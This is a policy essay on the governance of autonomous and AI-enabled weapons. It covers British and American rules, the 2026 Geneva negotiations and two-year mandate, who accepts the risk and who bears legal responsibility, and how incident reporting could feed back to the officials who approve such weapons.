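Britain is bound by Article 36, and military lawyers at its defence doctrine centre carry out the reviews. Britain's main rules on military AI are in Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024). They apply to all AI, from office software to weapons, and require each major defence organisation to have a senior officer for responsible AI. British policy also requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, a phrase about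 as flexible as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

The American directive requires a few very senior officials to approve a defined class of weapon, while Britain makes officers throughout the ministry responsible for all their AI. The British approach is better able to catch advisory software that feeds a wrong target into the targeting process, which the directive does not cover. The American approach makes it harder to field an autonomous weapon without any senior official noticing.

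### The Geneva text and the two-year mandate

International talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus. In September 2026 a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but did not settle whether it would be binding. The group had said in a 2023 report that states should, where necessary, limit the types of target a weapon may engage and the duration, area and scale of its operation. Whether the September text keeps that language is unconfirmed.

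American and Russian delegates secured the removal of requirements that systems operate "predictably" and "reliably" and that a person verify a target identified by AI before a strike, according to UNN's *The United States and Russia have relaxed rules for combat AI*, which relays a Washington Post report. They also had a provision on ethics removed.

The loss of "predictably" and "reliably" is probably the most important for improvised use, because those words would have given critics a basis for asking what trials a state had run and in which conditions. The verification rule was bound to be harder to agree on, because a state that wants to keep autonomous weapons could not accept it. Read literally, it would have ruled them out, since they attack without further human intervention.

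The review conference in November then had to decide what to do with the text. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference settled on "develop" because some delegations objected to "negotiate". On 21 November, states agreed on a mandate that gives the experts two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to A News.

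The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. The United States has preferred voluntary standards for some time. The best argument for its position is that the law of war already applies to these weapons and that states can agree on good practice sooner than on a treaty. However, when the United States proposed a code of conduct at the previous review conference, it found little support, as Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) describes.

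The Red Cross wants a binding ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrictions on the rest. It regretted the outcome in November and pointed to an October vote in a UN General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. The proposed ban on unpredictable weapons would directly affect testing, though states would have to decide how much evidence of predictability is enough.

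Treaty supporters wanted a deadline as well as a ban. *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement by Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Human Rights Watch argued in 2021 that states could leave the consensus system and write a treaty elsewhere, as they did for anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. Such a treaty could be finished sooner and cover more, but it would not bind Russia or the United States unless they joined.

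### Who accepts the risk and who answers for the attack

Risk acceptance is a formal decision, by a named authority, to use a system despite a stated remaining risk. Long-standing American purchasing rules match the official to the rating in the risk matrix. A programme manager can accept a Low or Medium risk. A Serious one goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a High one to the service's top acquisition official. Representatives of the users have to agree to the last two. (The Pentagon reorganised its buying offices in late 2025, so some of the titles may have changed.)

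Uncertainty in trial results can change which official must accept the risk. The munition's summer rating was Serious because its estimated rate of one wrongful attack in 3,000 flights was below one in 1,000, the programme's limit for the Remote probability level. If that estimate comes from a single wrongful attack in 3,000 trial flights, the 95 per cent upper bound is about one in 630, which is over the limit. A cautious analyst would then rate the risk High and send it to a more senior official.

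When the brigade commander sends the munition into snow, she accepts a risk that the purchasing system would have referred to someone far more senior. Commanders have to accept some risks in battle that no office has approved. But she can still make the decision explicit, and writing down the size of the risk might change her mind. The record needs only a few lines, stating that nobody has tested the munition in snow, that the chance of a wrongful attack may be as high as 63 per cent, that the approval covers this box until noon, and that she is the officer who accepts the risk.

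If the munition then kills a lorry driver, several people may share responsibility. The commander is responsible for ordering an attack without doing what was feasible to verify the target and protect civilians. An officer who knew of the missing trials and didn't report them may be held responsible for neglect of duty. A combatant commander may have to explain why units in the region were ignoring the limits of the approval. The soldier who entered the task exactly as ordered usually bears the least responsibility, unless the order was plainly unlawful.

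Criminal liability is harder to establish. A prosecutor generally has to show intent or knowledge, though some courts have accepted recklessness. A commander who honestly but carelessly believed that the munition worked in snow may have committed no crime. Treaty supporters worry about this gap. A written risk acceptance narrows it, because the commander could no longer say that she did not know of the risk. Since that gives her a reason not to write one, her superiors would have to require it.

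Under Article 91 of the First Additional Protocol, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for everything its armed forces do, even if no individual is held responsible, and may have to pay compensation if it breaks the rules. Manufacturers are better protected, at least in American courts. Since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988, a contractor can avoid liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them and the contractor disclosed any dangers that it knew about and the government didn't. The last condition gives a developer who knows that the recogniser fails in snow a reason to tell the government.

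### Getting incidents back to the people who approve

Monitoring is the part of the directive most likely to fail unnoticed. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials on ten military AI projects, including tools that identify targets. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor them after deployment. Officials on six had identified risks in operational use. The Pentagon division that teaches its responsible-AI guidelines had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February. The ten projects are a small sample of more than 300, and some were at an early stage, but a monitoring plan ought to exist before a weapon reaches a unit.

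A useful report would include the task, the software version, the conditions and what the weapon hit. Units would also have to report flights on which nothing went wrong, because otherwise analysts would know the number of wrongful attacks but not the rate. Aborted attacks belong in the record too, since each may be a wrongful attack that an operator stopped in time.

Officials can use those figures to set a threshold for suspending or restricting an approval. Suppose they approved the munition on the basis of one wrongful attack in 3,000 flights, and units report two in the first 400. If the approved rate were right, the chance of two or more in 400 flights would be less than 1 per cent. Officials should then suspend the approval, or at least restrict it to the conditions in which neither attack happened, while testers find out why.

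Units have reason not to report errors, because a crew that improvised against the rules may be punished, and so may the commander who allowed it. Civil aviation had a similar problem, and since 1976 NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American aviation. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Armed forces could do the same for honest tasking errors and near misses, though not for deliberate attacks on civilians or cases where someone hid the evidence. Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because details of a failed strike can help the enemy. A restricted database would still let testers and other brigades learn from the failure while a public report is delayed, as with the Minab inquiry.

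If a weapon has no data link, the launching unit may have nothing to report after a wrongful attack. The first account will then come from people on the ground, such as a hospital, a local official or the lorry driver's family. The reporting system therefore needs a way for them to make contact and someone assigned to match their accounts with the launch records.
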